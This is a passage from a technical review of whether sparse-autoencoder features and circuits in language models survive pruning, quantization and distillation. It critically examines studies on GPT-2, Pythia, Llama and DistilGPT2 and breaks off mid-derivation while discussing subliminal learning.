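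A better test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and check the model's predictions, but this can miss the same kind of problem. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning lowered the SAE's score on this test only from 0.989 to 0.964, where 1 means that inserting the SAE doesn't change the predictions. The score compares the pruned model with and without the SAE, so it doesn't show whether the pruned model works. In the same layers, Gupte and colleagues ablated features to remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. Magnitude pruning lowered the score for this from 0.30 to 0.13, and lowered a score for affecting one concept without disturbing others from 0.042 to 0.009. After pruning with Wanda instead, these two scores were 0.24 and 0.030.

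An SAE can reconstruct activations well without having found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. On real language models, SAEs with partly random components came close to ordinary ones on several standard tests, including one for causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A team that reports good scores for an old SAE on a compressed model should run a partly random SAE on the same tests. If it does equally well, the scores are no evidence that the original features survived.

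Comparisons of features' causal effects also need a control. Borobia and colleagues took the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned models and the 100 that matched worst, ablated them one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2% in every model, and they conclude that surviving features are no more important than lost ones.

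However, the measured changes seem too large to come from removing a single feature. In the unpruned Gemma 3, removing one feature out of 9,216 changed the predictions by an average KL divergence of about 0.70 in both groups. To remove it, the researchers replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, and these SAEs left about 37% of the variance unexplained. If they compared the result with the untouched model, most of the 0.70 probably came from the poor reconstruction, which would affect both groups equally and hide any difference between them. They could check this by measuring the change when they insert the full reconstruction without removing any feature.

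There is even less evidence about causal effects for rounding. Duan measured only whether features respond to the same tokens, and named causal tests as the next step. A blurred feature with a correlation of 0.8 might still work for steering, where its decoder vector matters more than when it activates. It would be riskier in a monitor, which has to be right about each request.

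## Whether circuits survive pruning and quantization

A circuit's parts depend on one another, so we can't tell whether it still works in a compressed model by counting the features the model has lost. A circuit can fail because many of its parts are slightly weakened, or keep working because a spare part takes over from a missing one. A researcher can search for the circuit again in the compressed model and compare the result with the original circuit. But as with sparse-autoencoder features, this comparison means little without measuring how much two searches of an unchanged model differ.

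### How much circuits differ when the model stays the same

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) made that measurement on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its main task was simple copying. The prompt contains six unrelated words, then ten more, then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. Four kinds of prompt each used words from a different frequency range, and a fifth, the control, sampled words roughly as often as they occur in the training data. Three separate sets of each kind gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

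ACDC, an automated method, found the circuits by testing a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC discards the connection, and the connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 56 have an overlap of 56/144, or 0.39. Circuits found on different sets of the same kind of prompt had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Yet they were almost perfectly interchangeable. On average, a circuit's accuracy on another set of the same kind was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own set.

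ACDC can find different circuits in one model because the model has more than one route to the answer. Suppose connections A and B each carry enough information for the task, and ACDC tests A first. If removing A changes the predictions by slightly less than the threshold, ACDC discards A and then has to keep B. If the change is slightly more than the threshold, ACDC keeps A and can discard B. A new set of prompts may change which connection ACDC keeps.

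Circuits from different kinds of prompt overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same kind, by 0.01 to 0.03. Someone who extracted one circuit from rare words and one from common words could easily conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms. To test whether it does, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared for all five kinds of prompt and added those that appeared for only one. The added connections helped 81% to 97% as much on the other kinds of prompt as on the kind they came from.

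The connections that ACDC kept for at least three of the five kinds of prompt recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping only the connections found for all five recovered just 14% of the accuracy in the largest model. A team that wants a circuit to compare with a compressed model should therefore run the search several times and keep the connections that appear in most runs.

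These tests are useful only if they can detect more than one mechanism, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two. They trained small transformers on prompts that begin with a cue. One cue means the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. They kept the six models in which ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table depended on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and each chose the correct one of two answers on only 58% of the other rule's prompts.

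The title's "one mechanism" is still a little too strong. In the largest model, circuits from less common words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from more common words scored only 72% on less common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits from less common words have more connections, and the pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement. But a circuit that lacks connections needed for rare words only partly explains how the model copies.

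They also swapped the residual stream at the last word between prompts from different frequency ranges. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the residual stream at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they report the result from the layer where the swap worked best. In two of those models that was the last layer, where the residual stream largely contains the answer, however the model computed it.

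### Settings that can hide a change

A common but more lenient test of circuits keeps all of a component's outgoing connections, including those that ACDC discarded, if the component has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the small core shared by all five kinds of prompt by 85 percentage points. The test could therefore easily miss damage to particular connections in a compressed model.

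Results also depend on what replaces the missing signals. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros instead of signals from corrupted prompts, the performance of circuits in the larger models fell to near chance. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Different discovery methods can also find different circuits. Circuits from a faster, gradient-based method had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC circuits of the same size.

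An overlap of 0.39 between the circuits of the largest Pythia model and its 4-bit copy would not be evidence that rounding had changed anything. A more informative test would keep only the original circuit's connections in the compressed model and check whether that model can still do the task. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, keeping only the compressed model's circuit in the original. Both models need the same prompts, ablation and rule about which connections to keep.

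### The names circuit under pruning

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways to see how Wang and colleagues' known 26-head circuit for the names task fails. They removed whole attention heads or MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights or at random, and did not retrain the model. The table gives each pruned model's accuracy on 300 sentences. The original model scored 94.8%.

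| Parts removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, chosen by weight size | 51.4% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Heads, chosen at random | 36.4% | 31.0% | 41.6% |
| Neurons, chosen by weight size | 17.7% | 33.7% | 42.2% |
| Neurons, chosen at random | 35.6% | 38.2% | 47.9% |

With only 30% removed, every version was close to or below the 50% that guessing between the two names would give. The experiment therefore shows how the circuit fails, but not the sparsity at which it starts to fail.

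Pruning the 30% of heads with the smallest weights removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads. Pruning 50% removed all the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers, and the model then performed close to chance.

Pruning 30% of neurons by weight size left all 26 heads intact, but the model preferred the wrong name 82% of the time. The name movers still copied a name to the output, but it was usually the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the other. The model could still find names and output one, but it no longer performed the second of the algorithm's three steps, removing the name that occurred twice.

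That points to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka swapped in activations from corrupted sentences, one head at a time, before and after pruning. By their measure, the S-inhibition heads lost more influence than any other class of head in all twelve versions. But the measure divides the average loss by its variation from case to case, so it is a poor guide to how much influence remains. Even where pruning had removed the S-inhibition heads entirely, the measure was only 0.37.

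The classes rank differently by their direct effect on the output. With 30% removed, the S-inhibition heads kept 18% to 50% of their original direct effect, depending on the type of pruning, while the name movers kept at most 9% and usually pushed the output towards the wrong name. The two results are compatible because S-inhibition heads affect the output mainly through the name movers, so they have little direct effect to lose.

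It is less clear why pruning the neurons caused the reversal. Faumi and Sumanathilaka blame the loss of the largest neurons, but they also say their method removes the neurons with the smallest input weights, and these claims can't both be right. The pruning may instead have emptied an early layer, because it ranked neurons across the whole model. In layer 1, the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on the original model was about 350 times its normal value after this pruning, but less than twice normal after the same number of neurons were pruned at random. Counting the surviving neurons in each layer would show whether this explanation is right.

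Accuracy rises from 17.7% to 42.2% as more neurons are removed, but this is not a recovery. The model's bias toward the wrong name shrinks because the signals that distinguish the two names weaken. Over the same range, perplexity rises from 75 to almost 19,000.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that the usual checks could miss a reversed circuit. A check that the heads are still present would certainly miss it. The model with the reversed circuit also has lower perplexity than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random (75 against 140), although it prefers the wrong name much more strongly. But both values are far above the original model's 11.5, so both models are clearly damaged, and a simple test of the names task reveals the reversal. The warning matters more for behaviours that nobody tests, and for pruning mild enough to leave perplexity almost unchanged, which the study did not include.

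### When backup parts help

GPT-2 small's backup name movers are an example of the Hydra effect, in which ablating an important head causes other heads to increase their contribution. This effect could in principle protect a circuit from pruning.

In the pruned versions of GPT-2 small, the backup heads did not preserve performance on the task. Pruning heads by weight size removed the backups along with the heads they back up. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead pruned 30% of the neurons by weight size, the backups survived, but their average effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two names went from 0.43 in favour of the right name to 0.51 in favour of the wrong one.

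This makes sense if the backups rely on the same upstream signals as the regular name movers. A backup head can replace the head it duplicates, but not an input that both need. Compression damages many parts of the model at once, so continued performance after ablating a few heads is not good evidence that the circuit will survive compression.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka did find signs of compensation in a different circuit, which handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. After they pruned heads based on the size of their weights, a head that helps compare the years influenced the answer more than before. They interpret this as the head taking over work from failing heads near the output, but a head can also look more important because less of the network around it is working. Any compensation was far from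 complete, since accuracy fell from 94% to 66% with 30% of heads removed and to 18% with 70% removed.

On the years task, pruning neurons by weight size left accuracy at 0.2% or lower at every pruning level, because the MLP blocks do most of the computation. Which parts of a model are dangerous to prune therefore depends on the circuit, and knowing which types of attention head are fragile on the names task would not have been enough to predict this result.

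### A weak signal or a broken computation

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, asked whether 2-bit rounding just does more of the same damage as 4-bit rounding. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual prompts in a fixed form, such as "The capital of France is". At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 27% of the facts it could recall at full precision, and the other three models lost about 12%. At 2 bits, all four models failed completely.

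Zhou and colleagues argue that quantization can make a model fail in two different ways. In *signal degradation*, the model does the same computation as before, but the signal for the right answer is too weak to determine the output. In *computation collapse*, parts of the model no longer work, so the right answer never forms. An example shows how to tell them apart. Suppose the first half of a network should pass the number 10 to the second half, which gives the right answer for anything above 8. If the quantized first half passes 7, the answer is wrong, but replacing the 7 with 10 fixes it. If the second half is broken, the answer stays wrong even when it receives 10.

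They made this replacement in the real models, pasting the full-precision model's residual stream into the rounded model at a single layer and word. The last word of the subject ("France") matters most for recalling a fact. Pasting the full-precision activation there in an early layer substantially raised the probability of the right answer in the 4-bit Llama but had almost no effect in the 2-bit model.

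Three other tests gave the same division:

- Reading the layers: Zhou and colleagues passed each layer's residual stream through the output matrix to see which word it favoured so far. In the 4-bit models, the right answer still gained probability in the later layers, even for facts the model got wrong, and usually finished among the top five. In the 2-bit models it never emerged, and it typically finished thousands of places down.
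- Ablation: they set activations to zero at each layer and word in turn. The 4-bit model depended on the same places as the original. The 2-bit model showed no clear pattern.
- Rounding a few layers: they rounded only the first layers of Llama to 2 bits and left the rest at full precision. With one layer rounded, the model still got 65% of the easier facts right. With two it got 42%, and with six only 2.5%. The later layers could not undo the early damage.

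Keeping the early layers at 4 or 8 bits and rounding the later ones to 2 also failed. The activations stopped resembling the original model's at the first 2-bit layer.

Part of the damage happens in the MLP blocks, where the sign of a neuron's gate largely determines whether the neuron is active. At 2 bits, more than 30% of the gates had the wrong sign. The most active 1% of neurons had an overlap of only about 0.1 with those in the original model, calculated as for circuits.

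The failure at 2 bits could come from the same kind of rounding error as at higher precision, only larger. Suppose a gate's sum should be 1, and rounding adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sign will be wrong about 2% of the time. Removing two more bits makes the error roughly four times as large, and the sign will then be wrong about 31% of the time. A steady increase in noise can therefore make a working part useless quite suddenly. Zhou and colleagues say that the two failures are not tied to particular numbers of bits, and a better 2-bit method might avoid the collapse. Distinguishing the two failures is useful because it suggests what a repair needs to do.

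A repair for signal degradation recovered between 64% and 81% of the lost facts without any retraining. It kept the first two layers of Llama and Mistral at 8 bits. In the other two models, where the damage was more evenly spread, it protected particularly sensitive weights throughout. It then amplified the output of whichever layer was most confident. Similar protection did not help the 2-bit models, and neither did a more advanced method of correcting rounding errors.

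The recovery rates probably overstate the repair's success somewhat. The test set contained only facts that the model lost under one 4-bit rounding, so a different rounding would recover some of them by chance and might lose others that the first had kept. A fair comparison would use all the facts the original model knew. Still, a chance effect would have to be very large to explain recoveries of this size, and it would not explain why the same approach fails at 2 bits.

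Zhou and colleagues rounded one type of weight at a time to 4 bits and tested the facts that Llama loses when all its weights are rounded. Llama kept 90% of these facts when they rounded only the weights that determine which positions attention heads attend to, but 54% when they rounded only the weights that determine what information the heads take from those positions. The pattern was similar in Mistral but weaker in the other two models. So in some models, claims about which words a head attends to may survive rounding better than claims about what information it passes on.

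These experiments show that a 4-bit model recalls facts at the same words and layers as the original. We would expect this if the circuit had survived, but a somewhat different set of heads at the same places could produce the same pattern. The experiments did not trace a circuit of individual heads, so they cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Rounding can also erase a deliberate edit to a circuit if the edit is smaller than the rounding step. For example, with a step of 0.1, weights of −0.23 and −0.18 both round to −0.20.

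### One head or thirty

If a circuit has only weakened, it should be possible to find the weak parts and restore them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tried this on three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, after rounding the activations, not the weights, to 4 bits. They replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with their full-precision values, left everything else rounded, and measured how much this recovered of the probability the right answer had lost.

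They compared two tasks made of random tokens. In induction, the model sees a token that has occurred before and should repeat whatever followed it the first time. In retrieval, the prompt lists 16 key-value pairs, and the model should give the value for one of the keys. For each task they selected the 12 heads that seemed most important and restored them one at a time.

Depending on the model, 7, 10 or 11 of the 12 heads helped on induction when restored alone, but only 0, 1 or 2 did on retrieval. Yet restoring the top 30 heads together recovered 59% to 74% of the loss on retrieval. A single connection can also be restored, by sending one head's correct output to just one later head. On retrieval, none of the 378 connections between heads gave a clear benefit when restored this way.

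The contrast between induction and retrieval may partly reflect how precisely Sathyanarayanan and Xu could measure each task. If 30 heads contribute equally to a recovery of 71%, each accounts for about 2%, which is easy to miss. In the largest model, the confidence interval for the recovery from 30 heads was more than twice as wide on retrieval as on induction, so small contributions from single heads would have been harder to detect on retrieval. They also caution that their few positive connections on induction might be due to chance. The difference between single heads and groups is better supported than the difference between the two tasks.

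Circuit research often tests components one at a time, but a search for the damage from pruning has to test groups of heads too. There are far too many groups of 30 heads to try them all, so the search depends on a good way of ranking heads first.

A repair to a quantized model needs to be tested on the original model too, because it may improve both. On the same task, Sathyanarayanan and Xu amplified the outputs of the 30 heads that normally attend most to the answer. In the quantized version of the largest model, this raised retrieval accuracy from 42% to 54%, slightly above the full-precision model's 52%. But the same kind of amplification raised the full-precision model to 61%. It had improved retrieval in general, and most of the gap caused by rounding remained.

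### Why counting neurons is not enough

An earlier study at a lower level of description, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), had more reassuring results. It compared neurons in several language models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, counting "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, and "salient" neurons, which contribute most to the model's predictions according to integrated gradients. Singh and Sajjad found no change drastic enough to discourage quantization.

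Quantization barely changed the number of dead neurons. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. Several of the other models had almost no dead neurons at any precision, so their counts could show little about the effect of quantization.

The number of salient neurons changed more. Across the three layers that Singh and Sajjad examined, quantizing from 16 to 4 bits raised the number from 966 to 1,104 in the small model Phi-2 and lowered it from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral 7B. Most of Mistral's loss was in the first layer, which went from 513 to 142. That is hard to describe as little change, although it may depend on the cutoff. A neuron counted as salient only if its score was above 80% of the highest score, so one unusually high score could push many other neurons below the cutoff.

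Counts like these also can't show whether the same neurons are salient before and after quantization. A model could have 1,000 salient neurons before and a completely different 1,000 afterwards. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by matching the most active neurons one by one. By that measure too, 4-bit models stayed close to the originals, so Singh and Sajjad's overall impression is probably right for the models they tested, but their counts are weak evidence for it.

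### More modular weights, but not simpler circuits

Pruning leaves fewer weights to explain, which might also make circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights with the pruning method Wanda, then retrained it. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy after 70% pruning, but after 90% pruning the model remained about 20 percentage points less accurate than the original.

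The weights did become more modular. Zhang sorted the neurons in each MLP block into groups, so that strong connections mostly stayed inside a group, and measured how much connection strength crossed between groups. The modularity score, which compares this measurement with the same one for randomly shuffled weights, rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

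Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. For each of 100 kinds of image, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes (single activations, or groups of them inside an attention head) that could reproduce the model's decisions about that kind when all other nodes were held at their averages. These circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned ones. Circuits for different kinds of image also shared at least as many nodes as they had before pruning. The pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

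The two results are compatible because modularity depends on how much connection strength crosses between groups of neurons, not on whether the model's output depends on those connections. Two groups joined by a single connection look almost separate in the weights. But if a decision depends on that connection, the circuit for that decision includes neurons from both groups.

Retraining alone can change a model, so Zhang included a control that retrained the original model in the same way without pruning it. Retraining enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58. Because a less accurate circuit can be smaller, Zhang also trimmed every circuit to the same level of agreement with its own model's decisions.

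A further correction limited a side effect of normalization. Ablating many nodes shrinks the activations, so dividing by their overall size makes the surviving ones larger than normal, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many. Without this limit, the pruned circuits could look smaller than the original ones, and a study might have reported that pruning simplifies circuits.

The evidence that pruning makes circuits slightly larger is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't make them smaller. Pruned models perform poorly under any kind of ablation. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. A circuit in a pruned model may therefore need extra nodes to stay accurate under the ablation used to test it. With a different type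 of ablation, one of the two models with 90% of weights removed no longer had clearly larger circuits.

Models may need to be sparse during training, not just pruned afterward, for their circuits to become simpler. Zhang points to language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, whose circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of ordinary models. Such a model has to learn its computation with few nonzero weights, whereas ordinary pruning removes weights from a computation the model has already learned.

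Zhang's last experiment is some of the best evidence that a circuit found before compression is still useful afterwards. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored only those in the original circuit for one kind of image at a time. This reversed 93% of the damage to performance on that kind of image after Wanda pruning and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after Zhang restored its circuit.

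An engineer could use such a circuit to decide which weights to protect. But this doesn't show that the retrained models still use the same nodes. The similar size of their circuits doesn't show it either, since two circuits can each contain 15% of the nodes and share few of them. A direct test would be to run each original circuit inside the retrained model, with all other nodes set to their averages.

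## What a distilled student keeps of its teacher's mechanism

A pruned or rounded model still has most of its original parts in their original places. A distilled student is a different network, and its usual training goal refers only to the teacher's outputs. For a prompt *x*, a language model gives each possible next word a score *f*ᵢ(*x*), which becomes a probability:

*p*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)/*T*)

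*T* is a "temperature" that spreads out the probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 when *T* is 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when *T* is 2, so a higher temperature gives the teacher's less likely words more weight in training. The distillation loss is the average KL divergence between the two models' probabilities:

*L* = average over *x* of KL(*p*(teacher) ‖ *p*(student))

This loss is zero for a student that adds three numbers in a different order from its teacher, so it can't determine which order the student learns. Other parts of the training narrow the possibilities. A student can't run a computation that needs more steps in sequence than its layers provide. It also has to match the teacher only on the training text, so a shortcut that works there is good enough. The starting weights matter too, because engineers often copy them from some of the teacher's layers.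 *How to Distill your BERT* (2023) found that, on one test of language understanding, students of Google's BERT model did significantly better under two distillation methods when they started from the teacher's lower layers.

### Number sequences in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, with DistilGPT2, a publicly available student with 82 million. Both have 12 attention heads per layer, but DistilGPT2 has 6 layers instead of 12, so some reorganization was unavoidable however the student was trained.

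The prompts contained four rising numbers among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and the model had to supply the next number. Haskins and Adams measured how far the model's score for that next number exceeded its score for the last number in the prompt. This lead averaged 6.1 in the teacher and 3.8 in the student.

To find each model's circuit, the researchers ablated attention heads and MLP blocks layer by layer, replacing their activations with averages from prompts with scrambled numbers. They kept the parts whose ablation reduced the lead by at least 20%, then tested the connections between those parts in a similar way. Each circuit alone preserved about 80% of its model's lead, and ablating it made the lead slightly negative.

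They identified each head's function mainly from its attention pattern, checked it with probes and activation swaps, and looked for a student head with the same function. In the table, L9H1 means head 1 in layer 9, counting from 0. The last two columns give the share of the lead that each model loses when the head is ablated.

| Job | GPT-2 head | DistilGPT2 head | Loss in GPT-2 | Loss in DistilGPT2 |
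|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link each number to earlier ones | L4H4 | L2H4 | 33% | 88% |
| Move the numbers to the last position | L7H11 | L3H11 | 42% | 73% |
| Help produce the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | 35% | 78% |
| Link repeated items | L1H5 | none found | 28% | – |

The student has no close counterpart of the teacher's MLP block in layer 8. That block pushed slightly towards repeating the last number, so losing it may have helped the student. But a missing counterpart is fairly weak evidence that the student dropped something, since even two searches of the same model can find different circuits. The evidence that the student merged parts is also indirect. The MLP block in the student's layer 4 resembles the teacher's blocks in layers 9 and 10, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and Haskins and Adams conclude that it performs the functions of both. But if the teacher's two blocks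 resemble each other, a student that kept only one of them would show similar values.

Haskins and Adams most emphasize the last two columns, which suggest that the student relies more heavily on each head. Part of the difference arises because the student starts with a smaller lead. In absolute terms, ablating the head that moves the numbers reduces the lead by nearly the same amount in both models, 2.5 in the teacher and 2.7 in the student. For the other two pairs, the reduction is larger in the student, rising from 2.0 to 3.3 and from 2.1 to 2.9.

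A student with half as many parts should also depend about twice as much on each one. Across all heads and MLP blocks, the average loss from ablating one part roughly quadrupled, from 3.1% in GPT-2 to 12.2% in DistilGPT2. Haskins and Adams repeated this measurement on two other pairs in which the student has half the teacher's layers. The average rose by a factor of 2.7 from BERT to DistilBERT and 2.6 from Llama 3.1 8B to a student with about 4 billion parameters. So halving the number of parts explains much of the effect but probably not all of it. There were exceptions, such as BERT's last MLP block. Ablating it reduced BERT's lead by 77%, while ablating the matching block in DistilBERT reduced the lead by only 5%.

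### Heads that kept their numbers

In all three matched pairs in the table, the student's head has the same number within its layer as the teacher's (4, 11 and 1). If the numbers were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,728.

The likely explanation is the student's starting weights. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (*What Survives Distillation?*, 2026) note that DistilGPT2 started from every other layer of GPT-2. If its layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, each student head in the table began as an exact copy of its partner. The teacher's head with no counterpart is in layer 1, which may not have been copied.

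Later training changed the student's copies. In GPT-2, head L9H1 promotes the current number as well as the next one. The current number is among the head's five strongest outputs in 59% of examples, compared with only 4% for the student's version of the head.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched the same two heads on the task of completing a range of years, which the student gets right 87% of the time and the teacher 94%. The heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. They describe this as the student moving the mechanism into an earlier layer, but if that layer was copied from the teacher, the mechanism was there before distillation began. Their other measurements also fit copying. At corresponding depths, the two models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 without fitting a rotation, which separately trained networks would need.

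Some results fit less well. Of four looser matches that Haskins and Adams found on the names task, only one pair shares a head number, and it again links the teacher's layer 4 with the student's layer 2. Only one of the two pairs of attention heads they matched between BERT and DistilBERT shares a head number, though those models do the number task badly and their heads have less distinct jobs. Comparing the weights of L9H1 and L4H1 directly would be a simple check. Training a student with the same design from random starting weights would show how much of the mechanism can come from output matching alone.

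On the names task, by contrast, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that DistilGPT2 gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 35% of sentences, compared with 95% for GPT-2, and that no student head replaces the name movers. The student lost the behaviour rather than keeping it through a new mechanism.

One proposal is that a circuit survives if its computation fits within the student's depth. But the longest chain in the names circuit has four steps (previous token heads, induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers), so it should fit in the student's six layers. In the teacher, both the names circuit and the years circuit depend on heads in the last few layers, so the position of those heads doesn't explain why only one circuit survived. Which layers the engineers copied from the teacher may matter more than how many layers the student has.

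### An alignment score that a failed student can pass

Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic score. It matches each teacher component *t* with the student component *s* of the same type whose activations are most similar, then calculates

*A* = (1/|*M*|) Σ *S*(*t*, *s*) × (1 − |*I*(*t*) − *I*(*s*)|)

Here *M* is the set of matched pairs and *S* is the similarity of their activations. *I* is a component's influence, meaning the damage from ablating it divided by the largest such damage in the same model. The highest possible score is 1.

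On number sequences, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.95, the Llama pair 0.98 and the BERT pair 0.89. But the GPT-2 pair also scored 0.92 on the names task, which the student can't do.

The score can be high in such cases because it gives every component equal weight, including the many that hardly affect the task. Suppose only five of a teacher's 100 components influence the answer, each with an influence of 1. The student has similar activations everywhere, but its counterparts to those five have no influence. The other 95 pairs each contribute 1 and the five important pairs contribute 0, so the score is 0.95 even though the student has lost the whole mechanism. Weighting each pair by the teacher component's influence would give a score of 0.

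The score also would not change if the student relied more on every component by the same factor. If every ablation did three times as much damage in the student as in the teacher, dividing by the largest damage in each model would cancel the difference.

For comparison, GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 on number sequences, although neither is the other's teacher. Using 100 prompts instead of 384 lowered the three teacher-student pairs' scores by 0.04 to 0.08 but didn't change their order. Haskins and Adams recommend using the score to choose between students that do a task about equally well, which is safer than treating 0.92 as evidence that a mechanism survived.

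### Training the student on the teacher's components

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried to make the student learn the teacher's mechanism by including it in the loss. The teacher was Llama 3 8B, and the students were Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. One task was to remember which object is in which box, for example by naming the object in one box after reading where the keys and the phone are. The other was to say what a character in a story believes, even when the character has missed a change.

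Their loss adds a penalty for each pair of matched attention heads:

*L* = *L*(answers) + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two heads arrange the same set of prompts. It is 1 if prompts close together in one head's activations are equally close in the other's, apart from overall scale. Rotating the activations doesn't affect it, so the heads don't have to share coordinates or even have the same number of dimensions.

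Wadhwa and colleagues chose the pairs by ablating one head at a time and comparing the effects on accuracy. Their formula measures both effects from the student's normal accuracy, which then cancels out, so it pairs heads whose ablation leaves the two models with similar accuracy. On the box task, the teacher normally scores 0.85 and the smaller student 0.68. A student head whose ablation lowers accuracy by 5 points, to 0.63, is paired with a teacher head whose ablation lowers it by 22 points, also to 0.63. Even if the drops were equal, the heads could do different things, since finding the right box and reading its contents may be equally important.

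Despite this crude rule, the paired heads helped. The table gives accuracy after each kind of training.

| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Answers only, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Answers only, circuit heads | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers and paired heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
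| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the smaller student's heads on new box prompts, because higher accuracy doesn't show that the student uses the teacher's mechanism. Training on answers alone raised the average CKA of the paired heads only from 0.37 to 0.41, while adding the penalty raised it to 0.71. The penalty directly trains the student to increase CKA, so two measurements outside the loss are better evidence. In three of the pairs, the student heads' average attention to the correct object was 0.37 before training, 0.44 after training on answers and 0.56 with the penalty. Across all pairs, the correlation between each student head's effect on the answer and that of its teacher counterpart was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 with the penalty.

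The experiment gives some evidence that training can make a student's mechanism more like its teacher's, and that training on answers alone does this only weakly. The first finding is limited because the method requires a student that can already do the task to some extent, so it strengthened and reshaped an existing circuit rather than installing a new one. The second is limited because the comparison of mechanisms used a student trained on the teacher's answers, not on its full probabilities, which contain more information. Wadhwa and colleagues also trained students on full probabilities. These students were about as accurate as those trained on answers alone, but the comparison of mechanisms did not include them.

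### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up something from its teacher that the training text doesn't mention. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

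Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between models with independent starting weights. A small calculation shows why a shared start would help. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small amount Δ, which produces the love of cats. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the number prompts, so the teacher's outputs there differ from the base model's by *J*Δ. If a copy of the base model takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

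Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

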